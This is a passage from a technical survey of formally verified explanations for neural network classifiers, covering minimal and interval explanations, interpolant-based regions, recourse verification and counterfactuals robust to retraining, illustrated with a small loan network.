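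The duality helps programs find further explanations. Once a program has found some flip sets, it can propose the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each and send it to the verifier. If the verifier proves that this set is an explanation, no smaller one exists. Otherwise, the counterexample reveals a flip set that the proposal missed, and the program adds it and tries again. Wu, Wu and Barrett decided against this search for images because it often fails to finish on large networks with many inputs, so VeriX finds a minimal set, which may not be the smallest.

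Ignatiev and colleagues use the connection to build their guaranteed counterfactuals. Their program finds a minimal flip set and a counterfactual that changes only those features. It then runs the deletion loop on the counterfactual instead of the original input, keeping the changed features fixed. The loop finds which other features must also stay fixed for the new decision to hold.

### The order of testing

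Testing features in a different order can change the size of the explanation as well as its content. Suppose the loan network also took savings into account, and changing savings by up to 0.12 could raise the score by 0.12. The applicant's score is 0.30 below the threshold. Freeing income uses up 0.24 of this margin, while freeing debt or savings uses up 0.12. If the loop tests debt and savings first, it frees both and returns {income}. If it tests income first, only 0.06 of the margin remains, which is too little to free debt or savings, so it returns {debt, savings}.

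Testing the least influential features first therefore tends to give smaller explanations. VeriX estimates a pixel's influence by blanking or inverting it and measuring how much the network's confidence falls. On MNIST digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order. On GTSRB traffic signs, the averages were closer, at 357 and 384 pixels.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which takes ε into account when it ranks the pixels. It lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε, computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and ranks pixels with higher bounds first. With this order, the average explanation for a convolutional traffic-sign network shrank from 569 pixels to 356.

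De Palma and colleagues rank by the gap between the predicted class and its strongest rival, since this gap is what the verifier has to keep positive. They compared the three orders on small fully connected networks with 50 neurons in each of two hidden layers:

| Order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 pixels | 852 | 311 |
| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| Gap to the rival, tighter bounds | 102 | 287 | 204 |
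| Gap to the rival, interval bounds | 83 | 287 | 221 |

Most of the improvement comes from using bounds at all. On MNIST, measuring the gap did worse than the simpler VeriX+ ranking, even though measuring the gap is better in principle.

Boumazouza and colleagues object that the approach is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their program, FAME, computes linear bounds on the network's scores. These give the most that each feature could reduce the margin, like the 0.24 and 0.12 in the savings example. FAME frees a batch of features whose combined reductions fit within the margin, then recomputes the bounds and looks for more. The bounds are tighter if they only have to hold when a limited number of features change at once, so FAME tries different limits on that number. With two classes, starting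 with the features that have the smallest reductions frees as many as the bound allows. With more classes, there is a separate limit for each rival class and finding the best set is NP-hard, so FAME picks greedily. FAME still uses an order, but that order comes from the same calculation that proves the result, and it is updated as the bounds are recomputed.

For a convolutional MNIST network, FAME's explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for VeriX+. FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the four networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, they had 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+. FAME's sets are minimal only relative to its own loose bounds. When Boumazouza and colleagues passed the MNIST sets to VeriX+ for exact checking, the average fell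 to 114 pixels and the total time rose to 34 seconds.

### Fewer queries and cheaper ones

The plain loop makes one query per feature, and each query is an NP-hard problem. VeriX took about three minutes per MNIST digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign. VeriX+ makes fewer queries by testing features in batches, starting with the first half of the ordered list. If the proof succeeds, every feature in the batch is free to vary. Otherwise, the program splits the batch and tests the parts. VeriX+ keeps the features in the same order, so it produces the same explanation as the plain loop.

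VeriX+ also speeds up individual queries by first checking the classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities, since a query can stop once the verifier fails to rule out one class. Together with the better feature order, these changes cut the average time from 439 seconds to 42 for a convolutional MNIST network, and from 1,898 seconds to 251 for a convolutional traffic-sign network. Batches help less when the explanation is large, because most of them fail and the program has to split them again.

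Running the same queries on a smaller network also saves time. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike and track the error this introduces. For each class, the merged network returns a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse does not hold, so when a proof fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes, the feature belongs in the explanation. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

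The toy network, where interval bounds proved that fixing the second and third of three inputs settles the decision, shows the process. The proof still works when all three hidden neurons are merged, with output ranges of 31 to 59 for the predicted class and 12 to 28 for the other. Fixing only the third input also settles the decision, but the proof fails on the merged network because the ranges, 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, overlap. Merging only two of the three neurons narrows them to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, and the proof succeeds.

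If this method runs to the end, it returns the same explanation as the plain loop. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB, where it still averaged 2.8 hours, down from 6.5. The advantage is clearer when time is limited, because every feature the program has not yet reached stays in the explanation. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the plain loop.

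The sampling method Anchors was faster, taking about half a second per digit, but Bassan and colleagues found that only 25% of its explanations for MNIST and 3% of those for CIFAR-10 were sufficient.

FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, exploits the fact that consecutive queries differ by only one feature or a few. It has three main techniques:

- It tests batches until a single feature fails, then goes through the remaining features of each batch one by one, since long runs of free features are unlikely after that point.
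- It saves the case splits that the verifier made in one query and starts the next query from them.
- When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and varies only the newly added feature.

On small fully connected networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as batch testing alone and returned explanations of the same size. On traffic signs, for example, the average time fell from 477 seconds to 30. Most of this gain came from the restricted search for counterexamples. On networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, saved case splits did not help, and the speed-up was much smaller. For the largest network on CIFAR-10 photographs, FaVeX was only 5% faster than testing features one at a time.

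A bank that can choose its model could make the problem easier by using a neural additive model, which gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to verify the small networks separately, and needs only a logarithmic number of queries. The loan network does not have this structure, because each of its neurons combines income and debt.

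### When the verifier runs out of time

The deletion loop assumes that every query ends in a proof or a counterexample. If a query times out, it is safe to keep the feature fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva show that the result is still a robust feature explanation, though it may not be minimal. An incomplete verifier has the same effect. When Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced their complete verifier with one that only computes bounds, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

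A reader of such an explanation cannot tell why a feature is in it. Changing the feature may really be able to reverse the decision, or the verifier may have given up. De Palma and colleagues separate the two cases by sorting the features into three groups:

- Invariant features may all vary together by up to ε without altering the decision, as long as the others stay fixed. The verifier has proved this.
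- Counterfactual features each come with an input on which the decision changes.
- Unknown features are those for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. A complete verifier leaves no features unknown, and the explanation is then an ordinary minimal one.

There is a further change in how the loop treats unknown features. The standard loop fixes a feature after a timeout, whereas FaVeX lets it keep varying in later queries. The regions are therefore larger and more likely to contain a counterexample that the search can find. De Palma and colleagues compared the two definitions on convolutional networks from certified training, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger:

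| ReLUs and dataset | Standard: counterfactual / unknown pixels | Time | Three-way: counterfactual / unknown pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, MNIST | 0 / 248 | 45 min | 160 / 94 | 10 min |
| 25,000, CIFAR-10 | 0 / 461 | 2.5 h | 210 / 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000, MNIST | 0 / 452 | 4.0 h | 207 / 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | 0 / 731 | 7.1 h | 467 / 266 | 109 min |

Under the standard definition, the program ran for up to seven hours per image and found no counterfactuals, so it had not shown that any pixel in the explanation was necessary. Under the three-way definition, it found hundreds in less than a third of the time, and the explanations grew by less than 3%.

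A counterfactual label does not prove that a feature must stay fixed. Suppose the verifier timed out on the loan applicant's first query, which lets debt vary. The standard loop would fix debt, prove that income can vary alone, and return {debt}. FaVeX would mark debt as unknown and let it vary alongside income in the next query, where it would find the counterfactual (0.42, 0.28). It would then label income as counterfactual, even though the verifier can prove that income alone may vary. The result would include a useful "if only" but no "even if", because no invariant feature is left.

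The formal definition is meant to exclude this. It requires that, for each feature of the explanation, the verifier cannot prove the decision stable when that feature varies along with the invariant ones. But the algorithm never checks this condition for the features it marks as counterfactual, and the paper's introductory example violates it. In a network with nine inputs trained on breast-cancer data, FaVeX labels the eighth feature counterfactual, although the standard loop proves that it can vary together with the five invariant features. The certificate for the invariant features remains valid. A counterfactual label, however, shows only that the feature took part in some change of decision, possibly in combination with unknown features, not that it has to stay fixed. One more query for each counterfactual feature, letting only that feature and the invariant ones vary, would catch the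 cases that the verifier can settle.

### Explanations of several hundred pixels

Huang and Marques-Silva list the size of explanations among the field's main challenges, citing the psychologist George Miller's paper on how few items people can hold in mind at once, "seven, plus or minus two". An explanation of 457 pixels out of 784 contains far more than that. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), computing the smallest explanations is not a realistic solution.

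People can take in many pixels at once when they form a recognisable shape. In VeriX's explanations for a network that steers taxiing aircraft, the pixels that must stay fixed trace the taxiway's centre line and its more distant edge. For convolutional traffic-sign networks, they mostly lie inside the sign. The explanations for handwritten digits are messier, with many pixels scattered over the empty background. In one image of a 2, the network relies on blank areas at the left and in the middle to rule out a 0 or a 3, so an explanation that showed only the pen strokes would be tidier but inaccurate.

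Which pixels are free depends as much on ε as on the network. For one image of a 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett found that every pixel was free at ε = 1%, so the explanation contained no pixels, while at ε = 100% very few were free. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still free. This shows the shape of the 0, and the user doesn't have to choose a single ε in advance, but each colour requires a separate run.

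Tables of personal data have no such visual shortcut. Ignatiev and colleagues computed minimal explanations for small ReLU networks on 21 datasets with an average of 27 features, allowing the free features to take any value. The explanations contained 19.7 features on average, with a median of 15. A rejected applicant learns little from a list of 15 facts that together guarantee the refusal. For the counterfactuals, changing a single feature was enough to get another decision in the median case, although about 17 others had to stay fixed to guarantee it. Limiting the changes to a realistic ε would shorten both lists of fixed features, but the guarantee would cover fewer people.

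Nobody in this line of work seems to have tested whether the explanations help their readers. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that explanations can be compared only by size, with smaller strictly better, because the verifier already guarantees correctness. But {income} and {debt} are the same size, so we can't use size to choose which one to show the applicant. Wu, Li and colleagues list usefulness to humans as a question for future work.

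They also found that explanation size is useful even if nobody reads the explanation. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network classified the digit correctly and 399 when it was wrong. For another digit classifier, they could use explanation size alone to tell a random CIFAR-10 photograph from a random digit 93% of the time, which was better than using the network's own confidence. An unusually large explanation is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but computing each explanation takes many verifier queries, while the confidence comes with the prediction.

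When a decision has several minimal explanations, *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) suggests showing either a smallest one or a score for each feature that reflects its role in all of them. One such score is the share of minimal explanations that contain the feature. For the loan applicant at ε = 0.12, income and debt would each get one half. This avoids favouring either feature, but it hides that income affects the network's output twice as much as debt, which becomes visible only at a larger ε.

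Some of the variety arises only because features are treated as independent. A loan form might ask for both monthly and annual income, and a box that lets one vary while the other stays fixed contains applicants who cannot exist. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They remove the redundant ones by comparing which possible inputs each explanation covers.

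## Regions described by relations between features

A minimal explanation divides the features into fixed and free ones, and a certified box limits each feature separately. The loan network's decision depends on income and debt together, so someone with a low income still gets the loan if their debt is low enough. Unlike a box, an inequality such as 2·income − debt > 0.5 can express that trade-off.

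### What a box leaves out

An interval explanation gives each feature a range, with a proof that the decision stays the same while every feature is within its range. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from a minimal explanation and widens one feature's range at a time until the proof fails. In the paper's example, a student's final mark is the higher of a research-project mark and a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework marks. A student with 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project gets a B, whatever the other marks are. Widening shows that any quiz mark up to 6.6, with any project mark from 7 to 8.8, also guarantees a B. In tests on random forests with 100 trees, the method widened some ranges on 35 of 38 datasets and took about seven seconds on average.

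The feature that the program widens first gets most of the room. Take an approved applicant at (0.53, 0.40). If the program starts with income, it can lower the minimum to just above 0.45, and debt can then go no higher than 0.40. If it starts with debt, the maximum rises to just under 0.515, and income can then go no lower than 0.53. These boxes overlap, but neither contains the other:

| Region in which the loan network approves everyone | Share of all possible inputs |
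|---|---|
| square around (0.53, 0.40) with δ = 0.05 | 1% |
| income above 0.45, debt at most 0.40 | 22% |
| income at least 0.53, debt below 0.515 | 24% |
| 2·income − debt > 0.5 and income + debt ≤ 1 | 19% |
| 2·income − debt > 0.5 and 2·debt − income < 0.5 | 37.5% |

The region in the last row contains every applicant the network approves. The region in the fourth row is smaller than either interval explanation, but it includes applicants that neither of them covers, such as the one at (0.30, 0.05). A box that included this applicant would have to keep debt below 0.10 for everyone in it, however high their income.

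With two features, a good box can still cover most of the approved inputs, but the share it covers falls sharply as features are added. Suppose a model accepts an input when ten features, each between 0 and 1, add up to at most 1. The largest box that fits inside this region lets each feature go up to 0.1, and it covers only 0.036% of the accepted inputs.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) compares explanations of different shapes on a small network with three features, each between 0 and 4. A minimal explanation fixes the first and third features, x1 and x3, and covers only a line. An interval explanation covers a box that fills 19% of the input space. The inequality x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees the same decision on half of the space, including the whole box.

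### One linear piece of the network

The regions in the fourth row of the table come directly from the network's structure. Each input turns some ReLU neurons on and leaves the others off. All the inputs with the same on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, on which the network is linear. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use this in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* to explain why a network made a particular decision. Their method runs the network once, writes one inequality for each neuron's state and one for each rival class, and removes the inequalities that follow from the others.

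For (0.53, 0.40), the first neuron is on, so 2·income − debt > 0. The second is off, so income + debt ≤ 1. On this piece, approval requires 2·income − debt > 0.5. This last inequality implies the first, so the fourth row lists only the other two.

This region leaves out the corner of the certified square near (0.58, 0.45), a triangle covering 4.5% of the square, where income and debt add up to more than 1. The network also approves everyone in that triangle, but with the second neuron on. So income + debt ≤ 1 marks where one linear piece ends and is not a condition for approval. An applicant with a debt of 0.40 who took it as advice might wrongly think that earning more than 0.60 would get them rejected.

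To answer "why not the other decision?", the method first looks for an input with the other decision on the same piece as the original input. The refused applicant at (0.30, 0.40) is on the same piece as (0.53, 0.40), which is approved, so the answer is that 2·income − debt equals 0.20 and would have to exceed 0.50. If the piece contains no input with the other decision, the program flips the state of one neuron, then two, and so on, until it finds a piece that does. In the worst case, this search is exponential in the number of neurons. Because the search is ordered by the number of flipped neurons rather than by distance, the piece it finds may be far from the applicant. Woods and colleagues report no experiments. They concede that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying", because the inequalities are numerous and each can involve every feature.

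Linear bounds can also produce a region of this kind. *PREMAP* (2024) uses them to approximate a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. For the square around (0.53, 0.40), the linear bound narrowly failed to prove approval everywhere, but it does prove approval in the part of the square where the bound is positive, which is where 1.85·income − 1.15·debt > 0.3755. This part covers all but 0.06% of the square. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also approximates preimages this way, because computing them exactly is intractable.

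### Extracting a region from a proof

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow any shape. They define a space explanation as a formula about the features such that every input satisfying it gets the same class. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, uses an SMT solver, which is a satisfiability solver that can handle arithmetic, like the one in MACE. For the approved applicant at (0.53, 0.40), the procedure would be:

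1. Write the network, the allowed range of each feature and the opposite decision, s ≤ 0, as one formula B. Some inputs satisfy B, since the network refuses some people.
2. Write the sample point as a formula A: income = 0.53 and debt = 0.40.
3. Have the solver prove that A and B contradict each other. They must, because the network approves this applicant.
4. Extract a Craig interpolant from the proof.

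A Craig interpolant of two contradictory formulas A and B is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. The shared variables here are income and debt. The region defined by I contains the sample point because I follows from A, and the network refuses nobody in that region because I contradicts B.

The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. If the second neuron is off, a refusal requires 2·income − debt ≤ 0.5, but the sample gives 0.66. The interpolant can put its threshold anywhere between these two numbers. SpEXplAIn offers several algorithms that make this choice differently. The one labelled "strong" would keep 2·income − debt ≥ 0.66, "mid" would use 0.58, and "weak" would go all the way to 2·income − debt > 0.5. (Logicians call a formula weaker when it rules out less, so weaker interpolants describe larger regions.)

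If the second neuron is on, income + debt must be at least 1, but the sample gives 0.93. The weak inequality is income + debt < 1, and the two together give the fourth row of the table, except for the points on the line income + debt = 1.

But the solver might rule out the second case differently. With the second neuron on, a refusal requires 2·debt − income ≥ 0.5, and the value for the sample is 0.27. A proof using this fact would yield 2·debt − income < 0.5 instead, and the interpolant would be the one in the fifth row, whose region contains every approved applicant. The region therefore depends on both the network and the proof the solver finds.

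### Making the formula shorter

Labbaf and colleagues then try to simplify the result with an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints in A that still contradicts B. Suppose an interpolant for the loan applicant contained three inequalities, 2·income − debt > 0.5, 2·debt − income < 0.5 and income + debt < 1. The first two are enough to contradict a refusal, so the program can drop the third, which shortens the formula and doubles the region. Woods and colleagues, by contrast, remove an inequality only if the region stays the same without it.

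A core is irreducible if it has no constraint left that the program could drop. Finding one takes more work than finding an ordinary core. Labbaf and colleagues tested both on three networks, which predicted heart-attack risk from medical measurements, predicted obesity level from habits and physical condition, and recognised MNIST digits. They allowed two hours for all the sample points of a dataset together. These are averages per explanation with the "weak" algorithm:

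| | Heart attack | Obesity | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 15 | 784 |
| Hidden neurons | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Classes | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Inequalities in the interpolant | 51 | 46 | 209 |
| Time | 0.04 s | 0.30 s | 10.4 s |
| With an ordinary core | 39 inequalities, 0.56 s | 42 inequalities, 35 s | timed out |
| With an irreducible core | 6.4 inequalities, 8.0 s | timed out | timed out |

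In each column, the number of inequalities in the interpolant is almost exactly the number of hidden neurons plus the number of rival classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the solver's proof mostly follows the sample's on-off pattern, and that the unsimplified explanation is close to the single linear piece that Woods and colleagues describe. If so, simplification is mostly responsible for separating the reasons for the decision from the network's internal workings.

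It would also explain the timings. The first proof is easy because every feature has a fixed value, so the solver only has to compute the network's output for one input. Dropping an inequality requires proving a claim about a whole region, which is the NP-hard problem in neural network verification. The method therefore takes longer to produce short formulas than long ones.

### Generality against readability

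On the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolants with minimal explanations and with interval explanations, which they computed using the verifier Marabou:

| Explanation | Features no longer tied to one value | Constraints | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant ("weak") | 100% | 51 | 1 | 0.04 s |

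SpEXplAIn computes the interpolant with only one solver call because it does not test features separately. On MNIST images resized to between 100 and 2,500 pixels, its running time stayed fairly stable, while VeriX's rose steeply because VeriX makes one query per pixel. But adding layers slowed SpEXplAIn more than VeriX, probably because SpEXplAIn's solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

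A feature counts in the second column even if it can move only slightly. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that interpolants and interval explanations overlap without either containing the other, as in the loan example. Using an interval explanation as formula A guarantees a region at least as large as the box. In the tests, these regions were strictly larger, but the formulas grew to 64 inequalities.

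Volume is a better measure of generality. Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, estimated it for the heart-attack network by drawing random points. The weak explanations covered 0.35% of the input space on average, and the strong ones 0.00077%. Even a volume of 0.35% can allow wide variation, since a box that let each of the 13 features vary over 65% of its range would have about the same volume. Plots of two features at a time can make the regions look large, because the weak explanations filled 49% of those plots on average.

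Leopardi and colleagues call the formulas "machine-level complex and unreadable". They suggest showing the user a simpler object inside the region, such as its longest line segment. For one patient, the segment is given by cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096·age for ages between 0.3 and 1, with both features scaled to [0,1]. The classification is certain everywhere on the segment because the region is convex. The equation is easy to read, but it loses most of the generality because it doesn't cover someone whose cholesterol is slightly off the line. In four of their illustrations, the region was also nearly round, so the direction of the longest segment was not very informative.

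Labbaf and colleagues also describe a less drastic simplification that fixes every feature except a chosen pair and describes the region for those two. With an irreducible core, this took 2.5 seconds for the heart-attack network and left about nine inequalities. The resulting regions follow even curved-looking boundaries closely, but they hold only for people who match the patient on the other 11 features. One plot shows risk increasing with age and with *lower* blood pressure. The paper presents this relation as resembling the real world, but high blood pressure is the usual risk factor, and the proof establishes only how the network behaves, not whether the relation is medically sound.

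The abstract calls the new explanations "more meaningful" than earlier ones, but the experiments measured regions and formulas, and no patients or doctors took part. For a loan applicant, inequalities between two or three named features could well be clearer than a box, because they show how much extra income makes up for a given debt, but fifty inequalities over 13 features are useful mainly to another program.

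### Regions with no achievable counterfactual

A region of refusals can be much more serious for people who have no way out of it. A person has recourse if some achievable change would get them the decision they want. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) test for recourse using reachable sets. A person's reachable set contains every input they could get to, given rules such as "age can only rise" or "a longer account history also means a higher age". If the model refuses every input in the set, the person has no recourse.

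In one example, a model decides loan applications using two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change only from no to yes. Of the 42 applicants with yes for both, 27 would default, so the most accurate model refuses them all. None of them can change either feature, so the 15 who would have repaid can never get a loan.

The program builds a reachable set by asking a solver for one possible change at a time and excluding those it has already found, until none are left. It then runs the model on every input in the set. This works for any model, including a neural network, but only if the features are discrete, because otherwise the list would never end. If the program has to stop early without finding an approval, it abstains. These are the shares of refused people with no recourse on three credit datasets:

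| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, so a lender could reduce the number of people without recourse by choosing XGBoost. The rules that link features matter a great deal. With only rules about which direction a feature can change and whether it must be a whole number, about 99% of the people whom logistic regression refused on HELOC appeared to have recourse. DiCE, which cannot enforce the rules that link features, recommended impossible changes to 42% of the people whom XGBoost refused.

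*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends this approach to continuous features by sampling from the reachable set instead of listing it. The method still needs only the model's outputs, but its guarantee is statistical.

Both methods check one person at a time. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) proves claims about everyone in a region, including people not in any dataset. A region is confined if nobody in it has recourse, and responsive if everybody does. The paper's program, ReVer, searches a region for the largest confined box. If there is none, the region is responsive.

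ReVer relies on Farkas' lemma, which also underlies several of the interpolation algorithms in SpEXplAIn. The lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative weights and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. The weights serve as a certificate. Suppose loan applicants can raise their income by at most 0.10 and cannot change their debt. Consider everyone with an income of at most 0.30 and a debt of at least 0.30. Doubling the two income limits and subtracting the debt limit gives

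2·(income + rise) − debt ≤ 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.50

Approval requires more than 0.50, so the box is confined. The argument holds for the whole loan network because the second neuron can only lower the score. If the region doesn't have to be a box, the same argument covers everyone with 2·income − debt ≤ 0.30.

ReVer works only for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression. Lawless and colleagues say it could in principle handle any model with a mixed-integer encoding, which includes ReLU networks, but the optimisation problem may become too large to solve. Checking a given region is easier than finding the largest one. To show that a box of applicants is confined, a neural network verifier only has to prove that the network refuses every input any of them could reach. In the loan example, that means extending the box's income range by 0.10 and running one ordinary verification query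 on the result. Proving a region responsive is harder, because each person may need a different change.

The researchers tested ReVer on groups of people who share characteristics they cannot change, such as age. On HELOC, it certified 54% of the 155 groups as responsive and none as confined, so the people without recourse were in mixed groups. Checking only the people in the training data would have declared 92% of the groups responsive, wrongly for 37% of all groups. ReVer took under five seconds on average.

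They also applied ReVer to a scoring system that Pennsylvania uses to assess an offender's risk of reoffending. They held age and gender fixed and let everything else change, including criminal history. ReVer found two groups that can never score as low-risk, one of them men aged 21 to 25. The analysis needed only the published scoring rules and no data about offenders.

Here too, boxes are easy to read but fit poorly. ReVer found at least 100 separate confined boxes on each of the three main datasets, and Lawless and colleagues suggest that more flexible shapes might describe the same people with fewer regions.

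Any such proof depends on which changes it assumes are possible. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) shows this for models that predict from labelled examples given with the query. Everyone has recourse if features have no limits and a person can change at least one, but some people may have none if every feature has limits and at least one cannot change. In the loan example, the applicant at (0.30, 0.40) has no recourse if income can rise by at most 0.10, but does if it can rise by 0.16.

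## Keeping a counterfactual valid when the network changes

If the bank retrains its network while the applicant is working towards a target, it may refuse the approval it promised, as happened at (0.46, 0.40) after a small change in one constant. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, note that the lender would then have contradicted itself and may be liable. They certify in advance that every network within a set distance of the current one would approve the target.

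### Every network within η

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. The loan network has nine: 2, −1 and 0 in the first neuron, 1, 1 and −1 in the second, and 1, −1 and −0.5 in the score. Write θ for the list of parameters and M_θ for the network that uses them. A target x′ is robust up to η if

M_θ′(x′) = M_θ(x′) for every θ′ with |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ η for every parameter i

Here the network varies while the input stays fixed, which is the reverse of certifying a counterfactual against noise in the person's own actions.

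For the loan network one can find the worst case by hand. Income and debt are positive, so the first neuron's sum is lowest when its weights and bias are all at the bottom of their ranges. At (0.46, 0.40) with η = 0.02,

h1 = 1.98·0.46 − 1.02·0.40 − 0.02 = 0.483

The second neuron stays off, because its sum is at most 1.02·0.86 − 0.98 = −0.10. The lowest score is therefore

s = 0.98·0.483 − 0.52 = −0.047

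and some network in the range refuses the applicant. The same calculation for other values gives:

| η | Lowest score at (0.46, 0.40) | Lowest score at (0.53, 0.40) | Income needed with debt at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | just above 0.450 |
| 0.02 | −0.047 | 0.089 | just above 0.484 |
| 0.05 | −0.144 | −0.0425 | just above 0.587 |

The target (0.53, 0.40) remains valid under every network change of up to 0.02, but not under every change of up to 0.05. Its exact limit is about 0.042, compared with 0.006 for (0.46, 0.40). Raising η from 0.02 to 0.05 increases the required income by 0.10, partly because the second neuron can then switch on and lower the score.

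Together, this certificate and the earlier one for the box around (0.53, 0.40) don't guarantee that the counterfactual stays valid when both the applicant's features and the network's parameters change. An applicant at the box's corner (0.48, 0.45) scores 0.01 on the current network, but that score can fall as low as −0.058 if the parameters also move by 0.02.

Jiang and colleagues also define an optional, stricter version, which requires every network in the range to keep refusing the original applicant. Otherwise a retrained network might approve the applicant without any change, making the advice unnecessary. The loan example easily meets this requirement, since the applicant's highest possible score at η = 0.05 is −0.15.

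### One query for infinitely many networks

To check a target, Jiang and colleagues replace each parameter θᵢ with the interval [θᵢ − η, θᵢ + η]. Running the target through this "interval abstraction" gives a range of scores. If the whole range is above the threshold, every network in the set approves. If the range straddles the threshold, they count the target as not robust.

Plain interval arithmetic is exact for the loan network because the network has only one hidden layer and no two neurons share a parameter. In a deeper network, two neurons may take input from the same earlier neuron, and interval arithmetic ignores this dependence just as it ignores shared inputs. A mixed-integer program avoids the problem by giving each neuron a single variable.

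The encoding needs one adjustment. A neuron's sum now multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value from the previous layer, and a linear program can't contain such products. But ReLU outputs are never negative, and neither are inputs scaled to [0,1]. The sum is therefore always lowest when every parameter is at its lowest and highest when every parameter is at its highest. Write hₖ for the values from the previous layer, wₖ for the weights and b for the bias:

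low = Σ (wₖ − η)·hₖ + b − η

high = Σ (wₖ + η)·hₖ + b + η

Both are linear in the hₖ. If the neuron's switch is on, its output can be any non-negative number between low and high. If the switch is off, the output is 0, which requires low to be at most 0. The solver minimises the score under these constraints. A non-negative minimum proves the claim under the convention of Jiang and colleagues, who count a score on the threshold as an approval. For the loan network, the minimum must be strictly positive. With more than two classes, the solver compares the lowest logit of the desired class with the highest logit of each other class.

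### How large η should be

Jiang and colleagues choose η in two ways, depending on how the bank retrains. A bank that fine-tunes, continuing to train the existing network on new data, can measure how far the parameters move. The researchers split each of four datasets in half, trained small networks on one half, and fine-tuned them on growing portions of the other. The largest parameter change generally rose with the amount of new data, up to about 0.3. Fine-tuning on 10% of the second half gave an η of 0.04 for HELOC and 0.091 for Give Me Some Credit.

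A bank that retrains from scratch can't use this method, because the new parameters may be arbitrarily far from the old ones. For that case, Jiang and colleagues treat η as a setting to tune. They retrain ten networks, generate counterfactuals that are robust up to a small η, and raise η until every counterfactual stays valid on all ten networks. An η of 0.02 was enough on both credit datasets, which is about how far fine-tuning on only 2% of the new data moves the parameters.

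An η chosen this way is a safety margin that worked on a validation set. The certificate still holds, but the range it covers probably does not contain the retrained networks.

### Searching for robust targets

The simplest way to generate a robust counterfactual is to run an existing search, test the result, and search for a more distant counterfactual if it fails. This worked well with the exact search of Mohammadi and colleagues. With a gradient search on the Adult census data, none of the counterfactuals passed the test at the larger η, although all stayed valid on the networks that Jiang and colleagues actually retrained.

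They also propose RNCE, which searches the training data for the nearest example that passes the test. It can then move back towards the applicant in small steps, keeping the closest point that still passes. RNCE finds a certified target whenever the training data contain one.

For each dataset they generated counterfactuals for 20 people, repeated this five times, and ran the results on 15 networks that they had retrained in different ways. The larger η is the fine-tuning value and the smaller one is 0.02:

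| Method | HELOC: still valid | Distance | Give Me Some Credit: still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest counterfactual | 22% | 0.014 | 63% | 0.016 |
| Nearest approved training example | 36% | 0.053 | 89% | 0.029 |
| Exact search with test, smaller η | 100% | 0.031 | 100% | 0.022 |
| Exact search with test, larger η | 100% | 0.049 | 100% | 0.032 |
| RNCE, smaller η | 100% | 0.083 | 100% | 0.040 |
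| RNCE, larger η | 100% | 0.150 | 100% | 0.084 |

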